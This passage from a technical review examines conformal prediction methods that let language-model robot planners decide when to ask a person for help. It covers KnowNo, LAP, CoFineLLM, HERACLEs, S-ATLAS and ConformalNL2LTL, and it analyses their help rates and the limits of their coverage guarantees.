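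Mullen and Manocha tested LAP with GPT-4 on KnowNo's tasks. On the simulated tabletop, it reduced the help rate from 30.1% to 8.9% at a success rate of 60%. In the kitchen, the product of both feasibility scores worked best, reducing the help rate from 63% to 42% at a success rate of 70%. They tried a wide range of thresholds instead of calibrating one, and compared the methods at equal success rates. LAP's scores separated right options from wrong ones better, which should also help after calibration, but both reductions were measured at success rates well below KnowNo's usual target of 85%.

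The object check can also remove the correct option. If the scene description lists a "mug" and the model writes "cup", a strict comparison gives the right action a score of zero, so any positive cut-off excludes it. Identifying objects from camera images can introduce further errors. In four of 20 trials by Mullen and Manocha, a vision-language model listed objects that were not there. They found a separate image-recognition score useful for screening these out.

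### Training the model to leave one option

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, retrain the language model so that its prediction sets shrink. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to the correct option. They add a penalty for sets that contain a wrong option as well as the correct one:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × penalty

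penalty = ψ × max(0, r − c)

Here c is the current confidence cut-off, 1 − q̂, and r is the model's highest confidence in any wrong option. The switch ψ is 1 if the correct option's confidence reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

If the cut-off is 0.2, the correct option scores 0.6 and a wrong option scores 0.3, the penalty is 0.1 and training lowers the wrong option's score. If the correct option scores only 0.1, the penalty is zero and only the cross-entropy loss applies. The model therefore learns to include the correct option in the set before it learns to make the set smaller.

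Training works by following the slope of the loss, which causes two difficulties. The first is that the cut-off depends on the model through a ranking of calibration scores. Wang and colleagues avoid differentiating this ranking by recomputing the cut-off every ten epochs and treating it as a constant in between. The second is that ψ jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope. They replace it with a smooth curve:

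ψ = 1 / (1 + e^(−T(p − c)))

where p is the confidence in the correct option and a larger T makes the curve steeper. Their list of experimental settings nevertheless gives the hard switch. Training can still work with it, because the penalty continues to slope with r.

The experiments used Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, in a simulated grid world with six possible actions. A typical mission was "put the yellow ball next to the red key". Wang and colleagues used 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for testing, with ε = 5%.

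| Training | Average set size | Steps with help | Missions without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.000 | 100% | 0% |
| Cross-entropy only | 1.138 | 12.7% | 41.2% |
| CoFineLLM | 1.109 | 9.7% | 49.8% |

Ordinary training on the robot's own tasks gave most of the improvement, and the penalty removed almost a quarter of the remaining questions. The penalty reduced the help rate from 3.7% to 1.0% with ε = 15%, but only from 14.4% to 13.3% with ε = 4%. With an older loss that David Stutz and colleagues had designed for image classifiers, the model asked for help at every step. The untrained model was confidently wrong, and the smooth curves in that loss are almost flat at such extreme confidence values, so the gradients were too small for training to correct the model.

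The developers need fresh calibration data after training. The model's scores have changed, so the old threshold is out of date. Recomputing it on the same calibration missions is not strictly valid, because those missions, unlike new ones, have influenced the model through the cut-off. The influence is probably small, since it passes through a single number. Wang and colleagues allow for a separate calibration set after training but don't require one. Coverage on their test missions was 98.7%, above the 95% target.

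Developers could also learn the nonconformity score without changing the language model. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network to compute the score from features such as an option's probability, its rank and its distance from the top option. This could help if a model's overconfidence varies with the difficulty of the request. They tested the method on route planning around obstacles, object detection and image classification, where its prediction sets were 4.7% to 9.9% smaller than those from fixed scores. They did not test it on language planners.

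### The same task in clear and ambiguous versions

Ivanova and colleagues used the paired tasks in AmbiK to compare KnowNo, LAP and the sampling method from *API Is Enough*. In one pair, the clear request is for coffee in a ceramic mug and the ambiguous one is for coffee in "a mug", in a kitchen that also has a glass mug. Scenes have about 23 objects on average.

They divide the ambiguous tasks by what the robot needs to know. In 42% of pairs the answer depends on the person's preferences, so the robot should ask. Common sense should be enough in 42.5% of pairs, and knowledge of safety should be enough in the other 15.5%. They calibrated on 100 tasks, half of them ambiguous, and tested on 800, with a target success rate of 80%. The table shows some of the help rates.

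| Method and model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo and LAP, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Sampling, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| Sampling, Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |

The conformal methods did not distinguish ambiguous tasks from clear ones. Some asked for help often and others never did, but each method's rate of asking was roughly the same for clear tasks as for preferences.

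Ivanova and colleagues also report how often the ambiguous version of a task had the larger prediction set, but these figures are inconsistent. They write that only the sampling method reached 10%, but their table lists 27% for KnowNo with GPT-3.5, even though KnowNo's sets never contained more than one option with that model. Even if the table is right, its highest figure, 44%, would not be impressive, because the ambiguous version would have the larger set in up to half of the pairs if set size were unrelated to ambiguity.

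The results are weaker evidence about conformal prediction itself. In clear tasks, KnowNo's sets contained between 9% and 36% of the keywords for the intended action, depending on the model. Keyword matching is not the same as coverage, but if the calibration and test tasks were exchangeable and had consistent labels, coverage should have been near 80% even with poor scores. The correct action may often have been missing from the list of options. The labels also differed for preference tasks, where calibration accepted any shortlisted object but the test required the one the person wanted.

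Implementation also seems to matter a lot. When Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo on its kitchen tasks, they got results similar to the original paper's, with a help rate of 85% and a success rate of 79%. Their version of LAP succeeded in only 17% of the same tasks, although Mullen and Manocha had found that LAP outperformed KnowNo on them.

In some AmbiK tasks, it is debatable whether the robot should ask. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) reuses 171 of the preference pairs but leaves out those that offer a choice between interchangeable tableware, cookware, containers or tools. In a blind review of 55 such ambiguous tasks, Derner chose to carry out 45, ask about nine and decline one. The choice between the ceramic and glass mugs is of this kind, so AmbiK may count some sensible decisions not to ask as errors.

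### Newer models and robots that lack the skill

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, apply the method to movements instead of plans written in words. A control program trained on human demonstrations proposes ten movements, and a learned simulator predicts their outcomes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash describes each outcome. Yuan and colleagues then score the descriptions and a "none of the above" option with an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, because it gives access to token probabilities.

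The robot uses the same rule as KnowNo to decide whether to act or ask. If the only remaining option is "none of the above", it asks the person to correct its movement by remote control and learns from the correction.

Their scoring first has the model list the intentions that the person might have:

P(option) = Σ P(option | intention) × P(intention | instruction), summed over the intentions.

Suppose a person asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten candidate movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that scores the options directly will favour the right-hand hole. If it first lists the person's possible intentions, including that they may be left-handed, it gives some probability to "none of the above". In tests with a target of 85%, listing intentions before scoring gave the best balance between coverage and questions. When the model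 reasoned step by step without listing intentions, it often identified ambiguity where there was none, and in some tests the robot asked nearly every time.

Asking questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points compared with an uncalibrated version. Yuan and colleagues note that their method could also work with vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, but they tested it only with a diffusion policy, another type of control program. *CPNav* (2026) likewise calibrates a vision-language model's scores for a list of navigation actions.

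### Ambiguous instructions and weak models

Yuan and colleagues treat an instruction as ambiguous when several options remain, but a weak model can also keep several options when the instruction is clear. In the microwave example, it might keep both the plastic and the metal bowl, just as it would keep two drawers when only the person knows which one is meant.

Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from the request and epistemic if it comes from the model. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues for addressing ambiguous requests with a clarifying question and missing knowledge with tools or a better model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that introspective planning cannot distinguish types of uncertainty, and warn that this could lead to unsafe behaviour in safety-critical systems.

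The planner in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) estimates the clarity of the task separately from the chance of success. Asking about ambiguity directly may reveal cases that the option scores miss, because language models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to analyse it but rarely ask for clarification when told to answer it (*Knowing but Not Showing*, 2026).

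*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) proposes varying the model to measure its uncertainty and varying the clarification to measure the request's ambiguity. A better model would rule out the metal bowl but still treat both drawers as possible. Varying the clarification separates the two cases less clearly, because adding "the plastic one" settles the microwave request just as "the top one" settles the drawer request. If the model lacks the information that metal is unsafe in a microwave, it would also rate "the metal one" as a reasonable clarification, and the test would count this gap in its knowledge as ambiguity in the request.

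Developers can have people label which calibration tasks are clear instead of relying on the model's judgement. A question about a clear task is then a sign of a weakness in the model or its scores. In Liang and colleagues' test, KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo asked unnecessary questions in about half of the clear tasks.

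## Planning temporal logic missions and coordinating robot teams

Language models make more mistakes when they plan long missions with rules about the order of the parts. Two planners from a group at Washington University in St. Louis give the model smaller decisions. HERACLEs leaves the order of subtasks to a conventional planning algorithm, and S-ATLAS has the robots in a team choose their actions one at a time. Both calibrate on whole sequences, as KnowNo does for long plans. Both can also try something else before asking a person, which may make the question unnecessary but can weaken the guarantee.

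### Ordinary sentences inside a formula

In HERACLEs, the user writes an LTL formula whose atomic propositions are subtasks in ordinary language. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, give an example with three subtasks:

- π₁: deliver a drink to location E
- π₂: deliver an apple to location E
- π₃: deliver the pen to location D

The formula, in which ∨ means "or", is

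◇π₃ ∧ (¬π₃ U (π₁ ∨ π₂))

The robot must eventually deliver the pen, but only after it has delivered a drink or an apple.

Conventional LTL planners need propositions about the robot's state, such as whether it is near the bottle or has grasped it. A single delivery takes four such propositions. For a mission with four deliveries and one rule about their order, Wang and colleagues needed four propositions and ten operators, compared with 16 and 46 in the conventional style. They leave out the "always" operator so that a finite plan can satisfy every formula.

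The shorter formula is easier to write but still partly ambiguous. Its symbols specify the order of the deliveries, but not whether "a drink" means water or Coke.

### From the formula to the next subtask

Before the mission starts, a program converts the formula into a finite automaton, a diagram of the stages that the mission can go through. The automaton for the example has three useful stages:

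| Stage | What moves the mission forward | What the robot must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Delivering a drink or an apple | Delivering the pen |
| Drink or apple delivered | Delivering the pen | Nothing |
| Finished | | |

Delivering the pen first would lead to a dead end, because no later action could make the formula true.

The robot then works through the automaton as follows:

1. The symbolic planner picks a subtask that brings the mission closer to the final stage. It also lists the subtasks that the robot must not complete in the meantime.
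2. The language model reads both and scores every action available to the robot. There were 17 in the main tests.
3. If one action passes the calibrated threshold, the robot carries it out and the model scores the next action.
4. If several pass, the robot marks the subtask as uncertain and requests a different one that would also advance the mission.
5. If there is no other subtask, the robot shows the remaining actions to a person.

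In the example, the planner first picks the drink. The prediction set contains two actions, going to location A and going to location D, so the robot requests another subtask. The planner switches to the apple, and the robot fetches it from location F, takes it to E, and then delivers the pen. Nobody had to say which drink to bring, and the user's formula allows either delivery.

Wang and colleagues prove that the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of missions. The proof relies on KnowNo's assumptions about people's answers and the robot's skills, and also assumes that the symbolic planner finds a suitable series of subtasks whenever one exists. The guarantee applies to the formula as written, so it offers no protection if the user wrote the wrong one.

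### How often HERACLEs asks for help

The main tests used 111 missions in which a robot moved objects such as cans, a bottle and a pen, and 71 of these missions had four to six subtasks. With requests for help switched off, HERACLEs and SayCan, both using GPT-3.5, each planned 96% of the one-subtask missions correctly. SayCan is an earlier planner that scores the same actions but reads the whole mission as one instruction. On the hardest missions, HERACLEs planned 93% correctly and SayCan 14%.

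Wang and colleagues then switched help on and compared HERACLEs with KnowNo, which received each mission as a hand-translated instruction.

| Model | Target | HERACLEs success | HERACLEs help rate | KnowNo help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 90% | 93.3% | 9% | 81% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 97.2% | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 91.0% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 98.1% | 24% | 71% |

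HERACLEs met every target. Each test mission had its own 20 calibration missions, and the researchers repeated the procedure 100 times, so the success rates are averages over many calibration sets. A robot that relied on a single set of 20 could do noticeably worse.

Asking for help more often did not always improve the success rate more. At the 90% target, Llama 3 8B asked for help more than twice as often as Llama 2 13B, but its success rate rose only from 89.7% without help to 91.0%, while Llama 2 13B's rose from 81.3% to 93.3%. Llama 3's confidence scores may have been less useful for identifying decisions it was about to get wrong.

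The difference from KnowNo comes mostly from splitting up the mission. Wang and colleagues showed this with a mission to deliver four objects in any order, which they wrote as a formula in four different ways. With Llama 2 13B and a 90% target, the help rate was 10% when each delivery was a separate subtask. It rose to 35% when one subtask covered two deliveries, 50% when it covered three and 85% when it covered all four. In the last version, the symbolic planner has nothing to split up, and HERACLEs works essentially like KnowNo. Splitting up the mission means the user has fewer questions to answer while it runs but more work to do beforehand.

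Switching subtasks probably contributed little. If the formula is ◇π₁ ∧ ◇π₂, the robot has to complete both subtasks, so switching to the second usually postpones the question about the first. A switch can make a question unnecessary if the formula contains an "or", but none of the formulas the paper quotes from these tests has one.

Two demonstrations in a robot simulator show the difference between switching to an alternative and asking the user for help. In the first, the robot could deliver either of two cans of Coke. It found the way to one can blocked, so the planner switched to the other. In the second, the robot had to bring a drink to location C twice, and both water and Coke remained in the prediction set. The planner had no alternative, so the robot asked the user.

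### Robots that choose in turn

S-ATLAS plans for teams, but its missions are written in ordinary language rather than LTL. In a typical mission, three robots must take bread, an apple and a tomato to the table and a potato to the sink, and robot 1 must not pick up a knife. The instruction doesn't assign the deliveries to particular robots, so the language model has to divide the work as well as plan it.

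The simplest way to apply KnowNo to a team is to treat the team as a single robot. Each option is then a combination of actions, one per robot. If each of N robots can choose from a set S of actions, there are |S|ᴺ combinations to score at every time step.

S-ATLAS has the robots choose in turn. The prompt for each robot contains the mission, everything the team did at earlier time steps, and the choices that other robots have already made at the current one. If robot 1 has chosen to fetch the tomato, robot 2 can therefore go for the bread. Each robot needs scores only for its own |S| actions, so the team needs N × |S| scores. In the main tests of Wang and colleagues, each robot had 28 possible actions:

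| Robots | Scores for joint choices | Scores for choices in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 784 | 56 |
| 3 | 21,952 | 84 |
| 10 | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 280 |
| 15 | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 420 |

Having the robots choose in turn also shows which one is uncertain. A joint prediction set might contain dozens of combinations that differ only in what robot 7 does, whereas in S-ATLAS only robot 7 would ask for help.

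To get a guarantee for the whole team, the developers arrange all the decisions in a mission into one sequence. A mission with N robots and H time steps has N × H decisions, ordered by time step and then by robot. Calibration then works as it does for a single robot's multi-step plan, and the same proof shows that the prediction sets contain the team's whole correct plan with probability at least 1 − ε.

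As with long plans, each decision needs higher coverage than the mission as a whole. If the decisions were independent and equally hard, 90% coverage for the mission would require 99.5% per decision with three robots and seven time steps (21 decisions), and 99.8% with 15 robots and four time steps (60 decisions).

### Tests with up to 15 robots

Wang and colleagues tested S-ATLAS on 110 simulated household missions, with 30 calibration missions for each. With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90%, the robots' plan was correct in 94.6% of missions, and the robots asked a person about 4.4% of their decisions. At a target of 95%, these figures rose to 96.6% and 8.1%. The robots asked for help more often when they used weaker models. At the 90% target, they asked about 8.9% of decisions with Llama 3 8B and 25% with Llama 2 7B.

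These rates are per decision, and a team makes many decisions. At 4.4%, a mission with 21 decisions would involve about one question on average. If each decision triggered a question independently of the others, a person would have to answer at least one in about 61% of such missions.

There is less evidence for the largest teams, because only 20 missions had ten robots and eight had 15. Without help, GPT-3.5 correctly planned 19 of the ten-robot missions and seven of the 15-robot missions, while neither Llama model correctly planned any of the 15-robot missions. The ten-robot missions were easier than the three-robot ones in some ways, since they took fewer time steps and some robots could stay idle.

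The comparison with joint choices used only two robots, because larger teams would have required too many scores.

| Model | Target | S-ATLAS help rate | Joint KnowNo help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 16% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 29% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 8% | 30% |

The two rates may not measure the same thing, because a joint decision covers both robots. Even if S-ATLAS's questions never fell on the same time step, the share of steps with a question would be at most twice its listed rate, which is still well below the joint method's rate in every row. S-ATLAS was also faster, taking three to four minutes per plan, compared with 23 to 24 for the joint method.

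KnowNo normally avoids long lists by having the language model propose a few options. Wang and colleagues tried this for teams, with GPT-3.5 proposing four joint actions at each step. At least one was valid in 95% of steps with one robot, 85% with two, 48% with three and 20% with ten. Asking for up to ten proposals hardly helped with three robots, where the figure stayed between 48% and 52%. The team would therefore often be left with "an option not listed here".

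### Trying another order

If a robot in S-ATLAS has several options left, it can call for a retry before asking a person. It randomly picks a new order for the robots, and they all choose again for that time step. The user sets W, the maximum number of retries per time step. A robot that still has several options after the last retry asks a person.

In one mission, three robots had to move several objects, including a water bottle inside a closed fridge. When robot 1 chose first, it had two options left, going to the bottle or to the fridge. Only the fridge remained when robot 2 chose first. Wang and colleagues allowed one retry in five missions where a robot had several options, and in two of them every prediction set was reduced to one option. They allowed no retries (W = 0) when they measured success rates, so those results don't show how retries affect reliability.

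Their theorem is nevertheless meant to guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε with retries. They argue that the distribution of missions can include a random order at each time step, so the calibration sequences also contain various orders and a retry draws another order from the same collection.

This argument is correct for any single order drawn at random, but the robots keep the first order that leaves every robot with a single option. The calibration sequences did not go through this selection. Retrying therefore favours orders in which the model is confident, including those in which it is wrong.

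### How much coverage retries can cost

Neither paper calculates the possible loss, but Boole's inequality bounds it. For a mission with one time step, where the orders the team might try are numbered 0 to W, let A_w be the event that the correct action is missing from at least one robot's set under order w. If the orders are random draws like those in calibration, each event has probability at most ε.

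Call the order that the team finally uses J. The team can fail only if A_J happens, and A_J can happen only if at least one of the events A₀ to A_W does. Hence

P(failure) ≤ P(A₀) + P(A₁) + … + P(A_W) ≤ (W + 1)ε

The guaranteed success rate falls from 1 − ε to 1 − (W + 1)ε. For a target failure rate of 5%, the guarantee is 90% with one retry and 80% with three.

The team can actually do this badly. Suppose that one robot's choice decides the outcome of 100 missions, and that the team starts with the order 1-2-3 and may retry once with 2-1-3:

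| Missions | Set under order 1-2-3 | Set under order 2-1-3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One wrong action | The correct action and another | Acts wrongly at once |
| 5 | The correct action and another | One wrong action | Retries, then acts wrongly |
| 90 | Contains the correct action | Contains the correct action | Succeeds |

Each order misses the correct action in five missions, but the team fails in ten. In the second row, the retry causes the failure, because without it the robot would have shown two actions to a person, who would have picked the correct one.

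Statisticians have studied this problem in a more general form. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing the smallest of several valid prediction sets generally invalidates the coverage guarantee. In its extreme example, one of K methods, chosen at random each time, returns an empty set and the others return every possible answer. Each method misses the answer with probability 1/K, but the smallest set is always the empty one, so it always misses. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets* (2026) makes a related point about informative sets, which are those that rule something out. A set that keeps every option cannot miss, so all the misses fall among the informative sets.

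Longer missions complicate the bound because the retry counter restarts at each time step. The failure rate is still at most (W + 1)ε if the correct team action doesn't depend on the order in which the robots choose and the prompts don't reveal the orders used at earlier steps. Any miss then also occurs in one of W + 1 fixed sequences, each of which uses a single order throughout.

If several plans are acceptable, however, the correct action can depend on which robot chooses first. With up to W retries at each of H time steps, the simple argument then has to cover all (W + 1)ᴴ combinations of orders. Allowing one retry at each of seven steps gives 128 combinations, and the bound guarantees nothing unless ε is below 0.8%.

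The real loss is probably much smaller than the bound. A new order changes little in the prompt besides the robot's number, so a model that is confidently wrong under one order will often be wrong under the others, and the bound counts these overlapping misses several times. But a retry is useful only if it changes the prediction sets, which can also change the misses.

One way to keep a guarantee with retries is to calibrate at a failure rate of ε/(W + 1), where ε is the target failure rate and W is the number of retries. Hegazy and colleagues describe this as a Bonferroni correction. With a 5% target and one retry, the rate would be 2.5%, which requires at least 39 calibration missions instead of 19. The 30 used in the S-ATLAS tests would be too few. The stricter rate would also lower the cut-off and keep more options in the prediction sets, which might cause more questions than the retries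 prevent.

The second option, which neither paper proposes, is to include the retries in the nonconformity score. For each calibration mission, the developers would run W + 1 random orders at every time step and record the lowest confidence in a correct action under any of them. The correct actions would then be in the sets for all the orders at once with a probability of at least 1 − ε, so the guarantee would hold whichever order the team kept. This works for whole missions under the same two conditions as before. It requires W + 1 times as many model queries during calibration, but the cut-off would fall only as far as the confidence differs between orders.

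### Whether switching subtasks has the same problem

HERACLEs also tries again when the model is uncertain, but with a different subtask. The apple may be a clearer request than the drink, which would give the model good reason to be more confident about it. Even so, the robot selects subtasks by the model's confidence, and the same ten missions fail if we replace the two orders in the table with the drink and the apple.

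Wang and colleagues' proof includes singleton prediction sets reached after a switch. They reason that the robot will choose correctly as long as the correct plan is in the prediction set, which happens with probability at least 1 − ε. But this probability applies to one sequence of prompts with one labelled plan, and after a switch the robot faces different prompts and needs different actions. If the labelled plan was to deliver a drink, for example, having that plan in the set does not show that the right actions for delivering an apple are also in the set.

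The proof would be more convincing if the robot switched only because an object was out of reach. An obstacle doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and the calibration missions could include similar obstacles. In the simulator, the robot successfully switched from one can of Coke to the other because the first was out of reach.

The same bound applies to switches caused by uncertainty. Suppose a mission can follow R series of subtasks, and the developers choose one at random for each calibration mission. The chance of a miss, averaged over the R series, is then at most ε, so the chance that at least one series contains a miss is at most Rε. If the developers calibrate only on the planner's first choice, even this bound is not guaranteed, because the other series may be harder.

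HERACLEs met its targets in tests that allowed switching, which is mildly reassuring. But Wang and colleagues don't report how many times the robot switched, and it had few chances to replace one subtask with another under the formulas they quote.

### Robot teams with missions in temporal logic

No planner published by November 2026 appears to give a conformal guarantee for a language model's choices when a robot team has a linear temporal logic (LTL) mission. S-ATLAS handles teams, HERACLEs handles LTL, and several recent systems cover parts of the problem.

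The closest work is *UMBRELLA* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which plans LTL missions for robots that have to reach moving targets. In its main simulation, 12 robots monitor and film wild animals, patrol an area and respond to poachers. The uncertainty is about where the animals will go, not what an instruction means. The system uses conformal prediction to draw a region around each animal's predicted position, and it never asks a person for help.

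The planner uses the regions to estimate how late a robot might be. If an animal may be up to 20 metres from its predicted position, and the robot moves 2 metres per second faster than the animal, the robot needs at most ten extra seconds to catch up. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, such time limits all hold for the first k subtasks. At their failure rate ε of 15%, this bound is only 52% for four subtasks, and multiplying the probabilities assumes that the prediction errors for different animals are independent. The result helps the planner compare assignments but does not guarantee a success rate for the mission.

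Using the regions still improved the plans. Tasks took 67.6 seconds on average, compared with 72.5 seconds when the planner used the predicted paths without regions, and the variance fell from 14.3 to 5.3.

Other work on robot teams uses a different temporal logic or none. *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems under Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) gives probabilistic guarantees for teams with random disturbances in their motion. It specifies missions in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous quantities such as distance. In *CommCP* (2026), robots exchange messages in ordinary language while they explore a building to answer questions about it, and conformal prediction helps keep the messages relevant.

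The related-work survey in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two separate lines of research. One uses conformal prediction, sometimes with temporal logic, for a robot among agents it cannot control. The other includes language-based planning for cooperating teams. Sundarsingh and colleagues list connecting their LTL translator to multi-robot planners as future work.

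Many parts of a temporal logic planner for robot teams already exist. HERACLEs adapted its symbolic planner from earlier work that included robot teams, so an automaton could assign subtasks to robots that then choose their actions in turn. Developers would have to calibrate on sequences that span subtasks, robots and time steps. If they also allowed new orderings and alternative subtasks, the calibration would have to account for every combination the team might try.

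## Translating instructions into temporal logic formulas

HERACLEs requires the user to write the LTL formula, which takes training that most people who instruct robots don't have. ConformalNL2LTL, which Sundarsingh and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, translates an ordinary sentence into the formula. It calibrates on whole sequences of decisions, as KnowNo does for long plans. The revised version queries a second language model before it asks a person.

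### Building the formula piece by piece

The user provides an instruction and a list of the robot's skills, such as moving, picking things up, putting them down and taking photos. The program needs no map or list of atomic propositions, because the language model works out the propositions from the instruction. Each prompt contains the allowed operators, the rules for naming propositions, some worked examples, the instruction and the formula so far. The model outputs one operator, one proposition or a slash that ends the formula.

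The program chooses each piece as follows:

1. It sends the prompt to the main model m times and scores each answer by its frequency, after discarding invalid answers and merging synonyms.
2. It keeps the answers with a frequency of at least 1 − q̂.
3. If one answer remains, the program adds it to the formula and moves on to the next piece.
4. If several remain, it sends the same prompt to the second model m times and builds a second set with the same threshold. It then keeps only the answers that are in both sets.
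5. If one answer is in both sets, the program adds it. If several are, a person chooses.
6. If no answer remains, or the person sees that the correct piece is missing, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

Take the instruction "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there". The correct formula is

◇(monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ □monument_3)

Sundarsingh and colleagues report that their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, instead wrote

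◇(monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ □monument_3

In the second formula, "always" is outside the brackets, so it applies from the first moment. If the robot starts anywhere else, it has already violated the formula, so no plan can satisfy it.

The table uses made-up counts to show the correct formula at each step of the loop. Each model gives ten answers, brackets count as pieces of the formula, and an answer stays only if its frequency is at least 0.2.

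| Formula so far | Main model | Second model | Piece added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | ◇ 10 | not asked | ◇ |
| ◇ | ( 10 | not asked | ( |
| ◇( | monument_3 7, photo 3 | monument_3 6, photo 4 | monument_3, chosen by a person |
| ◇(monument_3 | ∧ 10 | not asked | ∧ |
| ◇(monument_3 ∧ | photo 9, picture_3 1 | not asked | photo |
| ◇(monument_3 ∧ photo | ) 6, ∧ 4 | ∧ 9, ) 1 | ∧ |

At the sixth step, the main model prefers the closing bracket, which would lead to the wrong formula. The bracket falls below the cut-off in the second model's answers, so only ∧ is in both models' sets and the translator doesn't have to ask for help. The main model's answers then all agree on each of the last four pieces.

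The question at the third step was unnecessary, because "at the monument and taking a photo" means the same in either order. As in KnowNo's multi-step plans, though, the guarantee applies only if the person picks the main model's more frequent answer, monument_3, so the program must show how often the model gave each answer.

### One threshold for two models

If each model had its own threshold, calibrated at ε = 1%, each could lose a correct piece in 1% of scenarios. The intersection of their sets could then lose one in 2%. Sundarsingh and colleagues avoid this by giving each calibration scenario a single nonconformity score:

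score = 1 − (lowest frequency of a correct piece, over all steps and both models)

To compute it, the developers send every calibration prompt to both models, even when the main model is sure. Each prompt contains the correct formula up to that point. In the monument example, the lowest frequency in the table is 0.4, for the second ∧ in the main model's answers. The score would be 0.6 if no correct piece had a lower frequency at the steps where the table shows no second set.

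The proof that the intersection keeps the guarantee extends the one for long plans. Let yₜ be the correct piece at step t, and let Aₜ and Bₜ be the two models' sets:

the score is at most q̂
⇔ yₜ has a frequency of at least 1 − q̂ in both models at every step t
⇔ yₜ is in Aₜ and in Bₜ at every step t
⇔ yₜ is in Aₜ ∩ Bₜ at every step t

Calibration makes the first line true with probability at least 1 − ε, so the last line is true at least as often. In those scenarios the program builds the correct formula. If Aₜ contains one answer, it must be the correct piece. If Aₜ contains several, the correct piece is also in the intersection, where it is either the only answer left or one that the person can pick. The next prompt then contains a correct partial formula, as it did during calibration.

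The second model should make different mistakes from the main one, but it doesn't need to be better. Adding its frequencies to the score can only lower the minimum, so the cut-off is the same or lower and each model's set is the same or larger. Taking the intersection of the sets makes up for this if the models' wrong answers differ. If both models make the same mistakes, the system may ask the person more questions than it would with the main model alone, though the guarantee still holds.

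The program doesn't consult the second model when the main model's set has only one answer, even if that answer is wrong. Agreement among samples is weak evidence of correctness on hard tasks. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate each instruction into signal temporal logic five times. When the five translations agreed, they were wrong 37.5% of the time.

The program could query both models at every step. Some wrong singletons would then have an empty intersection with the other model's prediction set, so the translation would stop instead of giving the robot a wrong formula. The guaranteed success rate would stay the same, because a stopped translation also counts as a failure, but the program would need about twice as many queries.

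### What counts as a correct translation

The method guarantees that the finished formula is semantically equivalent to the labelled one (exactly the same plans satisfy both) in at least a fraction 1 − ε of scenarios. This assumes that calibration and test scenarios are drawn independently from the same distribution and that people answer correctly. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets, and it lacks KnowNo's extra allowance for an unrepresentative calibration set.

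A translation counts as correct only if its formula has exactly the same meaning as the correct formula, even if it is written differently. If the planner always finds a correct plan when one exists, the robot gets correct plans at the same rate as correct formulas.

The labelled formula records how the dataset's author read the instruction. If an instruction has two readings, as some with the word "while" do, only the labelled one counts as correct. In the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, 114 instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas, and no translator can match both formulas for the same text.

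### When the correct piece is never sampled

The proof has a gap when q̂ = 1. The theorem's sets then contain every answer the models could write, but the program lists only sampled answers. At any lower q̂ the two match, because an unsampled answer has a frequency of 0 and fails the cut-off.

This can happen easily at high targets. A calibration scenario has a score of 1 if either model misses the correct piece in all m samples at any step. With 200 calibration scenarios, the number of these scores that pushes q̂ to 1 is:

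| Target success rate | Score used as the threshold | Scenarios with a score of 1 needed for q̂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 191st smallest | 10 |
| 97% | 195th smallest | 6 |
| 99% | 199th smallest | 2 |

Suppose a correct piece goes unsampled in 3% of scenarios. With a target of 99%, q̂ would then equal 1 for about 98% of calibration sets. The program would keep every sampled answer, but the proof would support a success rate of only 97%.

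In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from the question alone whether the correct answer would be among the model's sampled answers. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, average coverage was 74% for the questions the classifier selected and 65% overall.

A translator could use a similar classifier to pass difficult instructions to a person before it starts. The classifier's mistakes would still limit the guarantee. If the correct answer is missing from the samples for a share ρ of the selected questions, Azizi's theorem gives

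1 − ε − ρ ≤ coverage among selected questions ≤ 1 − ρ

The problem could be serious on harder translation tasks. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that the samples agreed on a wrong formula in about 27% of all their signal temporal logic translations. A translator that had to choose from those samples could be right at most about 73% of the time.

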